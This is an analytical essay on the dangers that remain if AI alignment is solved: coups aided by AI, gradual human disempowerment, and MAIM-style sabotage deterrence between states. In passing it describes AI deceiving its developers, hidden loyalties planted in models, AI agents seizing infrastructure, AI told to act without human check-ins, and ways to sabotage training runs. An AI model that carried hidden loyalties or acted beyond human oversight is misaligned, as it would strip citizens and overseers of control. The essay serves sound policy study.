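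Scenarios in which a national leader takes part account for most of the 23%. nonplus considers two routes the likeliest. In one, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, and in the other, a democracy's elected leader teams up with a top AI company. Routes in which the head of a company acts without a head of government add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

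nonplus gives wide ranges and says that the figures mix gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are also gut estimates. So the ranking of the routes is more useful than the total. The total also depends on its two conditions. Someone who thought there was an even chance of both being met would get a little under 12% from this source of danger. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out a ruling class of a few thousand people, which could also cost everyone else their say.

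The "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, resembles the alliance between a government and a company. Researchers find that their AI has been deceiving them, slow down and manage to build a superintelligence that obeys. A small committee of company leaders and government officials controls it. Elections continue and most people prosper, but only because the committee's members watch one another and choose to allow it, since nobody outside the committee could force them to.

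### Tanks that nobody can hack

Some people who know armies well doubt that anyone could seize one with software. Steckler (2026) once commanded an American unit with about $400 million of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and guns. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, he says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they had controlled the internet and the power grid. The American armed forces have more than two million people and about 750 bases abroad, and most of their equipment is locked up, offline and operated by people.

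Armies also change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019. Steckler concludes that replacing existing military equipment with AI-run equipment would take a long time, during which people would become more alert to the danger. He adds that a takeover would require many unlikely things to happen together.

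Steckler's argument is about rogue AI and only partly applies to human plotters. It applies well to the head of a company, who has no authority over the army and would have to defeat it or build a rival force. It applies less well to a president, who can order the army to buy new weapons, appoint the people who choose them and dismiss generals who object. Plotters also need only enough force in the capital, and for everyone else to stay where they are, so they don't have to capture 750 foreign bases.

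Slow military procurement is probably the best protection at the moment, but it could fail in a war. If a rival's robots were winning battles, generals who had resisted automation for decades might accept it within months, leaving much less time to ask whom the robots would obey.

### A dispute over two limits

Governments have strong means of controlling AI companies, and the US government used some of them in 2026. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In response, the department labeled the company a supply chain risk.

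The Washington Post reported on 4 March that Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran "amid a bitter feud", in an article cited by *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked them in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

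Both uses that Anthropic refused would help someone stage a coup, although nobody has shown that the department wanted them for that. The episode supports the view that a government can stop a company that becomes too powerful. A state that can cut off a company's contracts and discourage others from doing business with it could probably also stop a chief executive who was building a private army.

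But the same power makes companies a weak check on governments. The department could turn to OpenAI, and other companies now had a reason to avoid the same treatment. nonplus estimates that an alliance between a head of government and a leading company is one of the two most likely routes to a seizure of power, and this kind of pressure could help bring one about. An elected government can also reasonably object to a private company deciding what its army may do, though that objection is weaker when the company's limit protects voters from the government.

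### Many AIs or one

*Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) argues that concentration of power is the greatest risk and that the best protection is to give almost everyone access to powerful AI. The writer Ramez Naam doubts that frontier AI is a natural monopoly, and he thinks people need strong AI to defend power grids and other essential systems. His earlier essay, *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), contrasts broad access with a future in which the most trustworthy people build a single superintelligence first. He sees no support in history for the second approach. He argues that plural societies have lasted and have done the most for their people, so the burden of proof is on anyone who wants AI in a few hands.

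Advanced AI could concentrate power, which is now fairly widely spread. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%, although nearly six billion people live without free and fair elections.

Naam concedes that a plural world would have accidents and malicious uses, as with every earlier technology. But some malicious uses of AI could be much worse than those of the printing press or the mobile phone. If 30 million people could use AI to make a deadly disease, a million good AI systems in other hands might not save everyone. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, takes the danger of concentrated power just as seriously. He thinks that once superintelligence exists, people will keep their civil liberties only if whoever controls it lets them. But he also warns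 that spreading AI widely would raise the catastrophic risks from competition, and he would prefer to pause development.

Equal access to a model would not give people equal power either. A company that can run ten million copies of an AI has a large advantage over a citizen who can afford ten, even if all the copies are identical. Computing power would also have to be fairly widely spread, and Dickens doesn't expect that to happen by itself.

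The two sides disagree less when they consider each AI ability separately. Forethought wants developers to share AI's general intellectual work and strategic advice as widely as possible, so that a president's opponents have advisers as good as the president's. It would restrict AI weapons design and place it under close government oversight. Hacking is harder to settle because the skill that lets a small group seize an army's robots also lets defenders secure them. Project Glasswing, which gave selected firms early use of Anthropic's hacking model for defence, is one compromise, but it also let a private company decide who would be defended first.

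Cotra proposes a simpler rule, that companies must sell outsiders any model they use internally. This would prevent the largest gaps in access, but it would also put the most dangerous models on the market as soon as their makers began using them. The rule would work better with an exception for a short list of abilities, but someone would have to check that companies did not use the exception to withhold everything valuable.

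### Rules that come before the leader

The most direct remedy is to change what models are aligned to. Cotra wants companies to be legally required to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive to secretly train a model to do something else. An AI soldier aligned this way would refuse to march on parliament. That would restore a check that human soldiers have provided, since coups have often failed when troops would not obey.

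The law has gaps, though. Planting a hidden loyalty in a model may not be illegal, so Forethought wants separate rules against it, and against helping anyone bypass an AI company's security. It is harder to decide what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court each call the other's orders unlawful. Leaders can also change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it, while armed Nazis lined the hall and the Communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding. An AI that followed whatever law was in force would probably have served the new government.

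Engineers could tell military AI to take no new action while the authorities disagree. But coups have usually succeeded because most of the army did nothing, so this rule would help a plotter who already controlled a few battalions. Combining the rule with divided command would be safer, because no single person could then direct enough AI forces to stage a coup. Forethought suggests that large orders should pass through several officers or need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judge able to veto them. This would slow an army down, and generals facing a faster enemy would resist it.

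Buying from several AI companies would protect an army against hidden loyalties, because a plotter would have to corrupt all of them. But as the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows, the more suppliers a government has, the less it matters if one refuses to help with something dangerous. Limits on what AI may do for a leader therefore need to be set by law, which binds every supplier, instead of by one company's terms of service.

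Outsiders also have to confirm that companies follow these rules. The White House commitment of September 2026 would do little to help them do so. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, complains that the auditors' reports go to each company's own board and not to any public authority. A board might catch a chief executive who was acting alone, but it would be much less useful if the board or the government were part of the plot.

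A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards before seizing power. Forethought still expects them to help, because many people who would take power if it were easy would never spend years making it easy. Some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract with another organisation, would be hard for one person to remove. Leaders may also be more willing to accept limits now than once one of them is clearly ahead.

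Forethought designed these remedies for democracies. They would not help if an autocracy overtook the democracies in AI, because its ruler would already be above the law that the AI obeyed. This is one of the two largest routes to a seizure of power in nonplus's estimate.

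## The case that people would lose influence gradually

People could lose their say over the future without anyone plotting a coup, if companies, governments and private citizens kept handing work to AI because it did the work better. This slow loss of human influence is usually called gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

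Kulveit and colleagues observe that markets and governments mostly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because employers need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. A government that let its population starve would soon have no revenue and no army. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this second kind of influence because nobody has ever lived without it. If AI could do nearly all the work, this influence would disappear, and votes and purchases might then achieve less as well.

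### Companies without workers

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe how a company might stop needing employees. In their scenario, an AI does a junior analyst's job faster and better for $10,000 a year, at most a fifth of what the analyst costs. The company stops hiring juniors, then lays some off, and later AI systems take over the managers' work too. An employer who would rather keep its staff has to compete with companies that have replaced theirs. Drago and Laine allow that unions, regulation and inertia could slow this down, and that some industries would hold out longer because they depend on prestige or personal contact.

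The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a more extreme version in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his story, companies adopt AI managers, and the most automated companies close deals fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. Eventually they can supply each other with materials, machines and electricity and need nothing from anyone else. Nobody sets out to hurt people, but the companies gradually use up farmland and drinking water, which people need and machines don't. Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a pressure, such as competition, that leads to much the same result whichever companies or people take part.

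Paul Christiano found the story hard to reconcile with alignment. He asked why a company's AI wouldn't warn the board if it served the shareholders. Critch answered that the board would already have told it to stop checking in, because meetings with humans slow a company down. Each board tells its AI to act alone while wishing that the other boards wouldn't do the same. As the AI follows these instructions, the owners gradually know less about their company.

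Critch's story is a believable account of how owners could lose touch with what they own. It is less convincing as an account of extinction, because owners running out of water would have an overwhelming reason to give a new instruction, and an aligned AI would follow it. Critch also described the AI in his story as highly but not perfectly aligned, so his ending doesn't quite fit the assumption that alignment is solved.

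### A state that lives on AI taxes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on its citizens' wages and spending. Then AI takes over most of the work. The economy grows and revenue triples to $300 billion, but only $15 billion of it now depends on citizens' work. Three AI companies pay the rest in equal shares.

| | Before | After |
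|---|---|---|
| Revenue that depends on citizens' work | 80% | 5% |
| Loss from a month-long general strike, as a share of the year's revenue | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| Loss if one of the three AI companies left the country | Small | 32% |
| Tax the state gets back from $1 billion spent on schools | $1.5 billion | $0.15 billion |

The last row assumes that the spending used to add $5 billion to pupils' lifetime earnings, that the state takes 30% of this in tax, and that AI cuts the value of the pupils' extra skills by 90%.

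In this hypothetical country, no AI has disobeyed anyone. The tax office's AI collects every dollar owed. The companies' AI systems write accurate, persuasive briefings in favour of lower taxes, and the finance minister's AI correctly reports that losing one company would cut the budget by a third. The citizens may be much richer than before, since the state could double its spending on them and still have money left over. But the government would now save money by neglecting them, which used to lose it money.

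Elections are citizens' main remaining protection, and other ways of reaching officials may weaken. Großmann points out that sending hundreds of comments, applications or legal filings used to take a lot of labour, but with AI people can easily send enough to overwhelm offices set up for the amount humans would write. One citizen's letter would then count for less.

### Ideas without people

Ideas have also depended on living people to spread them, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it would die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make much of the art and news and provide much of people's companionship, so a harmful idea could keep spreading even if it ruined its believers.

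Tom Davidson of Forethought, a critic of the larger argument, accepts this point but replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people would still be the audience. Those who consumed harmful material would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what audiences want. He pointed to anonymous accounts, run by people with very little money in India and Pakistan, that influence right-wing political discussion in the United States. The comparison with AI isn't perfect, since an AI would have an owner who could change what it produced, but many owners would be content with whatever held people's attention.

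Kulveit and colleagues worry most about how the economy, the state and culture would affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. A government that depends on those companies has a reason to let them, and AI gives the government new ways to influence what citizens believe, which makes organised resistance harder. These effects could also run in the opposite direction, because people start out with nearly all the money and all the votes and could use each to protect the other. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons why the harmful direction is possible, but no measurements showing that it would prevail.

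### Oil states, and Norway

Drago and Laine compare a state that lives on AI revenue with one that lives on oil revenue. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly, and to have more poverty, than countries with varied economies. Economists call this the "resource curse." A government that can sell oil or minerals gains little by educating its people. Drago and Laine expect an "intelligence curse" to work the same way.

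The outcome varies widely even in their own examples. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths in childhood fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 per thousand to 109, and most people stayed very poor. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with that record.

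Eibl and Hertog think rulers share resource money when they fear they would otherwise lose power. If loyal AI systems could put down any revolt, a ruler like Oman's would lose this reason to share it.

Norway is the best-known exception. About 30% of its state revenue comes from oil, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia, and Norwegians live very well. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, so voters could insist on a share. Norway is strong evidence that a government with a rich resource need not neglect its people. But it still gets most of its revenue from other sources, and it needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, army and oil platforms. No country has ever managed without its people's work, so we can't be sure from the history of oil states what would happen in one that did. Even Drago and Laine's best case is a richer, more unequal Norway in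 which nobody can rise by their own work.

Citizens could be in a worse position with AI than with oil for two reasons. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, and Drago and Laine expect no such limit on AI. Oil also lies under a particular country, which can charge companies for access to it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that AI companies instead present themselves as bringing the resource, so the government is their customer.

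Many countries might therefore lose tax revenue from work without gaining much from AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country whose AI comes from a foreign multinational that charges local firms a licence fee and books the profit abroad. In the simulation, ordinary corporate tax reaches almost none of that profit, while a levy on digital services raises money. The foreign owner also reinvests its profits and gradually buys up the country's capital. A tax on fees leaving the country, with the proceeds rebated, does most to limit this. The size of the AI profit in the model is an assumption, so the ranking of the taxes is more informative than the amounts.

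Norway's example suggests deciding who gets the money before it arrives. The token-tax proposal likewise calls for governments to act early, before they lose their reason to care about citizens, by taxing AI use according to the amount of text or other data that models process. But the tax would make governments more dependent on AI, so citizens would also need a legal claim to the proceeds.

### Would people see it coming?

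People with honest AI advisers would probably notice that they were losing influence and try to stop it. Davidson makes this objection most fully. People would own the AI systems by default, so they would receive the profits. If AI systems did earn their own incomes, governments could tax those incomes at more than 50%. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and companies could ask a truthful superintelligence whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong reasons to act on the answer. Because the change would be slow, people could deal with problems as they appeared. Davidson guesses that everybody losing power even though alignment is solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

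Other critics stress politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, notes that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse. In their scenario, he argues, people slide towards disaster without serious opposition, although new technologies have always provoked movements for and against them. He isn't reassured, because he expects the conflict itself to be one of the most disruptive effects of AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist.

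Kulveit's answer to Davidson was that formal power can survive long after real power has gone. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. Ministers could likewise keep signing laws that AI systems wrote and nobody else read closely. But the example also supports the critics, because British kings knew they were losing power, and Charles I went to war with Parliament over it and was executed.

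Ownership may also protect people less than it seems. Someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or state payments has nothing to fall back on if a government changes the rules. Most people own little anyway, and Davidson agrees that only a small fraction would have significant capital income and that most could lose influence without anyone plotting against them. So his objection applies mainly to the wealthy, and the loss to everyone else could still be a catastrophe.

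### The price of staying in charge

The dispute about competition is harder to settle. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an interview with Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that even a personal AI perfectly aligned with its owner would not save people, because ordinary competition would push everyone to hand over more to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist to be displaced by those who don't.

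How quickly people would lose influence depends on how much they must give up to stay in control and how often they must do so. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One hands every decision to AI and grows 10% a year, while the other gives up some growth to keep people in charge.

| Cost of keeping people in charge | Size relative to the rival after 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
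| A single loss of 5% | 95% | 95% |
| One percentage point of growth every year | 91% | 63% |
| Five percentage points of growth every year | 63% | 10% |

Critics of the gradual case think that if alignment were solved, AIs could serve people's interests with little loss of competitiveness. An owner could tell an AI to compete without restraint and to consult people only about how to use the winnings. Keeping people alive would also be cheap. Basic food for everyone costs roughly 1% of world output today, and a country that cut its annual growth from 10% to 9.9% to pay for it would be only about 4% behind after 50 years.

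Kulveit and those who agree with him expect human checks to always be a disadvantage, because people will always be slower than machines at checking decisions and owners who skip the checks will gain each time. This is plausible for decisions that must be made in seconds, such as trades or air defence. It is less plausible for the decisions that matter most to citizens, such as who pays tax and who may vote, where a delay of weeks does little harm.

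### Nobody has to intend it

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies a gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents and no single defining event. The result could closely resemble the aftermath of a coup, with a small elite in control, perhaps permanently. But safeguards against coups would do little to prevent it. An AI that refuses illegal orders would still do an accountant's job if the employer asked, and inspectors looking for hidden loyalties would find none. Remedies would have to change who owns AI, where tax money goes and which decisions the law reserves for people.

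Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their money. They would take a move towards Saudi Arabia's dependence on a single source as a sign of the "intelligence curse". In the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of countries' revenue in 2022. Revenue alone is a weak signal, since Norway would partly fail the test because of its oil income, even though it spends heavily on its citizens. The evidence would be stronger if governments that relied more on AI companies also spent a smaller share of their revenue on citizens, or stopped passing laws that most voters wanted and the companies opposed. If those governments kept raising pensions and health spending while fewer people worked, that would count against the argument.

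Researchers could test the claim about competition more directly by comparing companies that require human approval for major decisions with similar companies that don't. If the first group kept its market share for years as AI improved, keeping humans in charge would be only a small competitive disadvantage. If boards kept dropping the requirement and cited competition as the reason, Critch's account would look much stronger.

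Changes in individuals are harder to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real use of chatbots for cases where relying on AI gives people a distorted picture of reality or leads them to value judgments that aren't really their own. If people who rely on AI in this way outcompeted people working without it, important work could drift away from what people value. But the study distinguishes this from ordinary deference, which can be harmless. Someone who lets an AI plan a journey has not lost influence, so how often people take AI's advice would be a poor measure of whether they were losing it.

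## The case that rival states would deter one another

A country's rivals might be able to force it to slow down its AI projects, even though no world government can order it to. Some strategists therefore think the danger left after alignment would mainly be a problem between great powers, which governments could manage much as they have managed nuclear rivalry.

The fullest version of this case is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. It argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could respond to them, perhaps even weapons that disarmed a nuclear rival. Other states would threaten to sabotage its project rather than wait to see how it used that power, and a government that expected sabotage would hold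 back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even if the other strikes first.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) present Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) both as a forecast and as advice. They expect states to attack each other's AI projects in any case, and want governments to make the attacks more predictable through warnings, talks and inspections. They see MAIM as a way to get through some dangerous years until states can move to a verifiable arrangement.

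### How the sabotage would escalate

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to begin with quiet measures and turn to more violent ones only if those fail.

| Step | What a rival might do | How the target might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Learn what the project is building and where | Tighten security |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupt a training run through a hacker or an insider | Go back to the last undamaged copy of the model |
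| Open cyberattack | Shut down a data centre's power or cooling | Repair the site, move the work or retaliate |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres with missiles or drones | Spread computing over many sites, or retaliate |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI | Give in, or go to war |

Starting with milder steps gives the target time to back down and shows that the rival is serious. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* includes more extreme steps, such as assassinating AI researchers or exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States to wreck electronics across the country.

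The threat works only if rivals can see what a project is doing, can disrupt it, and have made roughly clear what would provoke them to do so. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the target must believe its rival would attack, and must fear the attack more than it wants what the project could bring.

### Keeping AI from criminals but not from rivals

The strategy's other two parts are nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals by tracking advanced chips, guarding trained models against theft and building models to refuse dangerous requests. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and army, and making chips at home so that a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would not cut off the supply.

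Nonproliferation conflicts with MAIM because security that keeps thieves out also keeps out foreign spies and saboteurs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the narrow range of security MAIM needs, strong enough to stop non-state groups but weak enough for rival states to see and sabotage the project. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want companies to reach the highest security level. The range of workable security will narrow if AI gives a criminal gang the hacking skill of a small intelligence agency.

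### What solving alignment would change

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival's AI project threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of its AI. Solving alignment would remove much of the threat from a loss of control, but make the threat from an AI under the rival's control more likely. Russia, for example, would have less reason to fear that an American superintelligence might escape and more that it would do what Washington wanted.

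Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a racing state's allies would be gravely concerned, because a runaway AI would threaten them too. But if Britain trusted that an American system was aligned, it would have much less reason to help stop the project, and perhaps only America's enemies would still want to. Some of the allies' fear would remain, because they might not be able to check whether a developer in a hurry had used the reliable alignment method.

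Solving alignment would also make holding back less attractive to the state that is ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race to a nuclear standoff. Let V be the value of winning a nuclear war, D the damage from the enemy's retaliation, I the cost of attacking, and π the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. A first strike pays only if V exceeds

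V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With I = 1, D = 100 and π = 10%, winning would have to be worth more than 910 for a state to start a war. Doubling the damage, D, raises the threshold to 1,810, so states have less reason to start a more destructive war. In the paper's model of the AI race, the threshold for deploying AI doesn't depend on D, because a state that waits could still suffer a disaster caused by its rival's AI. Fear of rogue AI therefore doesn't deter states from deploying it.

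MAIM is meant to restore the logic of nuclear deterrence by penalizing the state that races. If both sides hold back, waiting is safe again, and each state's fear of losing control of its own AI becomes a real reason not to race, but a reliable alignment method would remove that reason.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state values sole control of superintelligence at 100, losing control of it at −200, and holding back at 0. With a one-in-five chance of losing control, a finished project is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 on average. Once alignment is solved, it is worth 100. Let W be the value of a finished project and C be what the state loses if sabotage succeeds. Racing is no better than holding back once the chance that sabotage succeeds reaches W / (W + C).

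| What successful sabotage costs the state | Chance of success needed, alignment unsolved | Chance of success needed, alignment solved |
|---|---|---|
| The project (10) | 80% | 91% |
| The project and much wider punishment (100) | 29% | 50% |

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models self-interested states for which winning the race can do more harm than good, so a state might choose to pause for its own sake. Loss of control is the clearest example of such a harm, and solving alignment would largely remove it. Rivals would then need more reliable sabotage or harsher punishment to get the same restraint.

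Solving alignment would also remove one reason to want a standoff. Delaney compares a future that America and China share after a long slowdown with one that America dominates after racing ahead, and multiplies the value of each by the chance that people solve alignment on that path. If slowing down raised that chance from 40% to 80%, an American who ignored the risk of war would prefer the standoff even if the shared future were worth only slightly more than half as much. If alignment is already solved, a slowdown can't raise that chance, so the shared future would have to be better in itself, by enough to justify the risk of war. The danger of a small group seizing power is a good reason to think it might be.

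### What a foreign government could see

Training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of chips in enormous data centres, which are hard to hide or bury because they give off so much heat. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax, so capable spy agencies can learn a good deal. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, reply that developers might learn to train models across many scattered sites or build underground.

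A state that can see a rival's data centre still can't tell from it what the models inside can do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than MAIM's proponents admit. MIRI points out that developers themselves can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that a model's abilities can grow considerably after its main training. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research, whereas a foreign agency would have only stolen documents and intercepted messages.

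Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI objects that this is circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to detect. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence and would push states towards early attacks even without MAIM. They are right, but that doesn't show that MAIM would reduce the danger. A government that had promised to attack any project that reached a certain point might bomb a harmless one because it couldn't tell how far the project had got.

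AI is harder to inspect than nuclear missiles were. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how nuclear inspectors told a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same by measuring the neutrons its warheads gave off. No comparable measurement shows in advance whether an AI will do harm.

### Where the line would lie

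Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation of AI without people. The concern is sensible because a recursion could turn a lead of months into a decisive one, but companies approach that point gradually. If AI did 60% of the research last year, 75% this year and 88% next year, no single step would seem worth a war. Strategists call this kind of gradual advance salami slicing. MIRI also warns that a recursion might move too fast for rivals to notice and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years.

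They also argue that a red line need not be exact to deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no one has brought down the American power grid. But both governments would notice a blackout on the same day, whereas they could easily disagree for months about whether a laboratory's research had become fully automatic.

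MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. NIPP (2026), an American defence-policy institute, objects to treating AI like a class of weapons that inspectors can count and limit, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Yet it describes the contest as one over computing power, chip factories and talent, and inspectors can count the first two. MIRI's line would mean giving up medicines and other benefits that advanced AI might bring, and people would find that harder to accept once alignment was solved.

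### Whether sabotage would work, and whether it would start a war

A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to an earlier copy of the model. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both without stopping either.

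A delay may be enough, though. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. Sabotage that delayed the United States by six months would have erased its lead, and a rival that has caught up has less to fear. The delay would have to come before AI took over the research and progress sped up.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote another objection, from researchers at RAND. A state that obeys the threat gives up its project, and a state that defies it loses the project to sabotage, so a state may as well defy it. The first row of the table above shows the same problem. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against attack would slow it down, and that refusing all inspections would reveal a state's intentions, so its rivals could justify stronger measures. This reply relies on the higher steps of escalation, which are the most likely to start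 a war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the danger would grow as projects become harder to sabotage in secret, because only the threat of missiles would then remain. Cyberattacks are risky too. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The target could therefore deter the saboteur. A crisis elsewhere could make things worse, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

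Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for tensions that come from superintelligence itself. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, and its rivals are defending themselves. They also say that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack, because sabotage stops a project before it becomes dangerous. That answers some of Wildeford and Delaney's comparisons with nuclear weapons. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early attacks to warn the target that it has crossed a line, and an anonymous attack is a poor warning because the target may blame the wrong country or think it was an accident.

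Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60% chance that America would back down. Together these imply about a 25% chance that all three would happen. The estimates are personal judgements, and they don't cover whether the standoff would last. The 70% figure needs rethinking for a world with solved alignment, because Delaney bases it partly on the possibility that a misaligned American superintelligence could overpower China too.

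### What governments have done, and the alternatives

American policy has so far leaned towards winning the AI race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a commission advised Congress in 2024 to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, and that the government's 2025 action plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. *AI Security Priorities*, a 2026 research agenda, calls on the United States to threaten sanctions and other penalties against states that steal its AI models or attack its AI infrastructure, "filling a significant gap in U.S. strategy". Such a policy would discourage the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

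Others want deterrence without sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, however fast anyone's AI progresses. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes resilience, mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threats of preventive war. Neither plan requires anyone to recognise when a rival's project becomes intolerable. But resilience might not protect other countries if one country's lead became large enough, which is the situation MAIM is meant to prevent.

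### What would show that the conditions hold

A government could test how well its intelligence agency can judge foreign companies by having it assess a domestic one. The agency would use only the methods it uses abroad to estimate how far the company had automated its research, and officials would then check the estimate against the company's records. If the estimate were badly wrong, nobody should trust the agency's estimates for foreign companies.

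Accidents could show how well sabotage would work. When a fire or power failure stops a large data centre, companies could record how long they take to get back on schedule. Recovering within days, or successfully training leading models across many small sites, would suggest that rivals could do little without missiles.

American and Chinese officials could test the line by separately judging which of the same 20 imaginary projects would justify an attack. Close agreement would suggest that each could predict the other's reaction. They should run the exercise twice, once assuming that the AI might escape control and once assuming that it would reliably obey its owner. If they agreed only in the first case, the line would depend on the fear of losing control, which solving alignment would remove.

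## Whether aligned AI could help rivals cooperate

A standoff that rests on threats of sabotage can still end in a war that neither side wants, so rivals would usually do better to make a deal. People who expect aligned AI to handle the remaining dangers hope it will help rivals agree, while those who expect competition to override cooperation think one side would break any agreement once that was to its advantage. Knowing why rivals fail to agree helps in judging between these views.

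The political scientist James Fearon gave an influential answer for wars. War always destroys something, so two states could both gain by settling in advance on the terms they expect a war to produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon imagines two players dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30.

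Fearon considers three reasons why sensible leaders might fight anyway. They may have secrets and a motive to lie about them. They may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, which he calls a commitment problem. Or they may be fighting over something that can't be divided. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies these reasons to the AI race and concludes that secrets and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

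### Secrets, and negotiators that forget them

Suppose both of Fearon's players are sure they would win. Each then values a fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. At least one player is wrong, and evidence could correct the mistake, but the player who has that evidence may gain more by keeping it secret.

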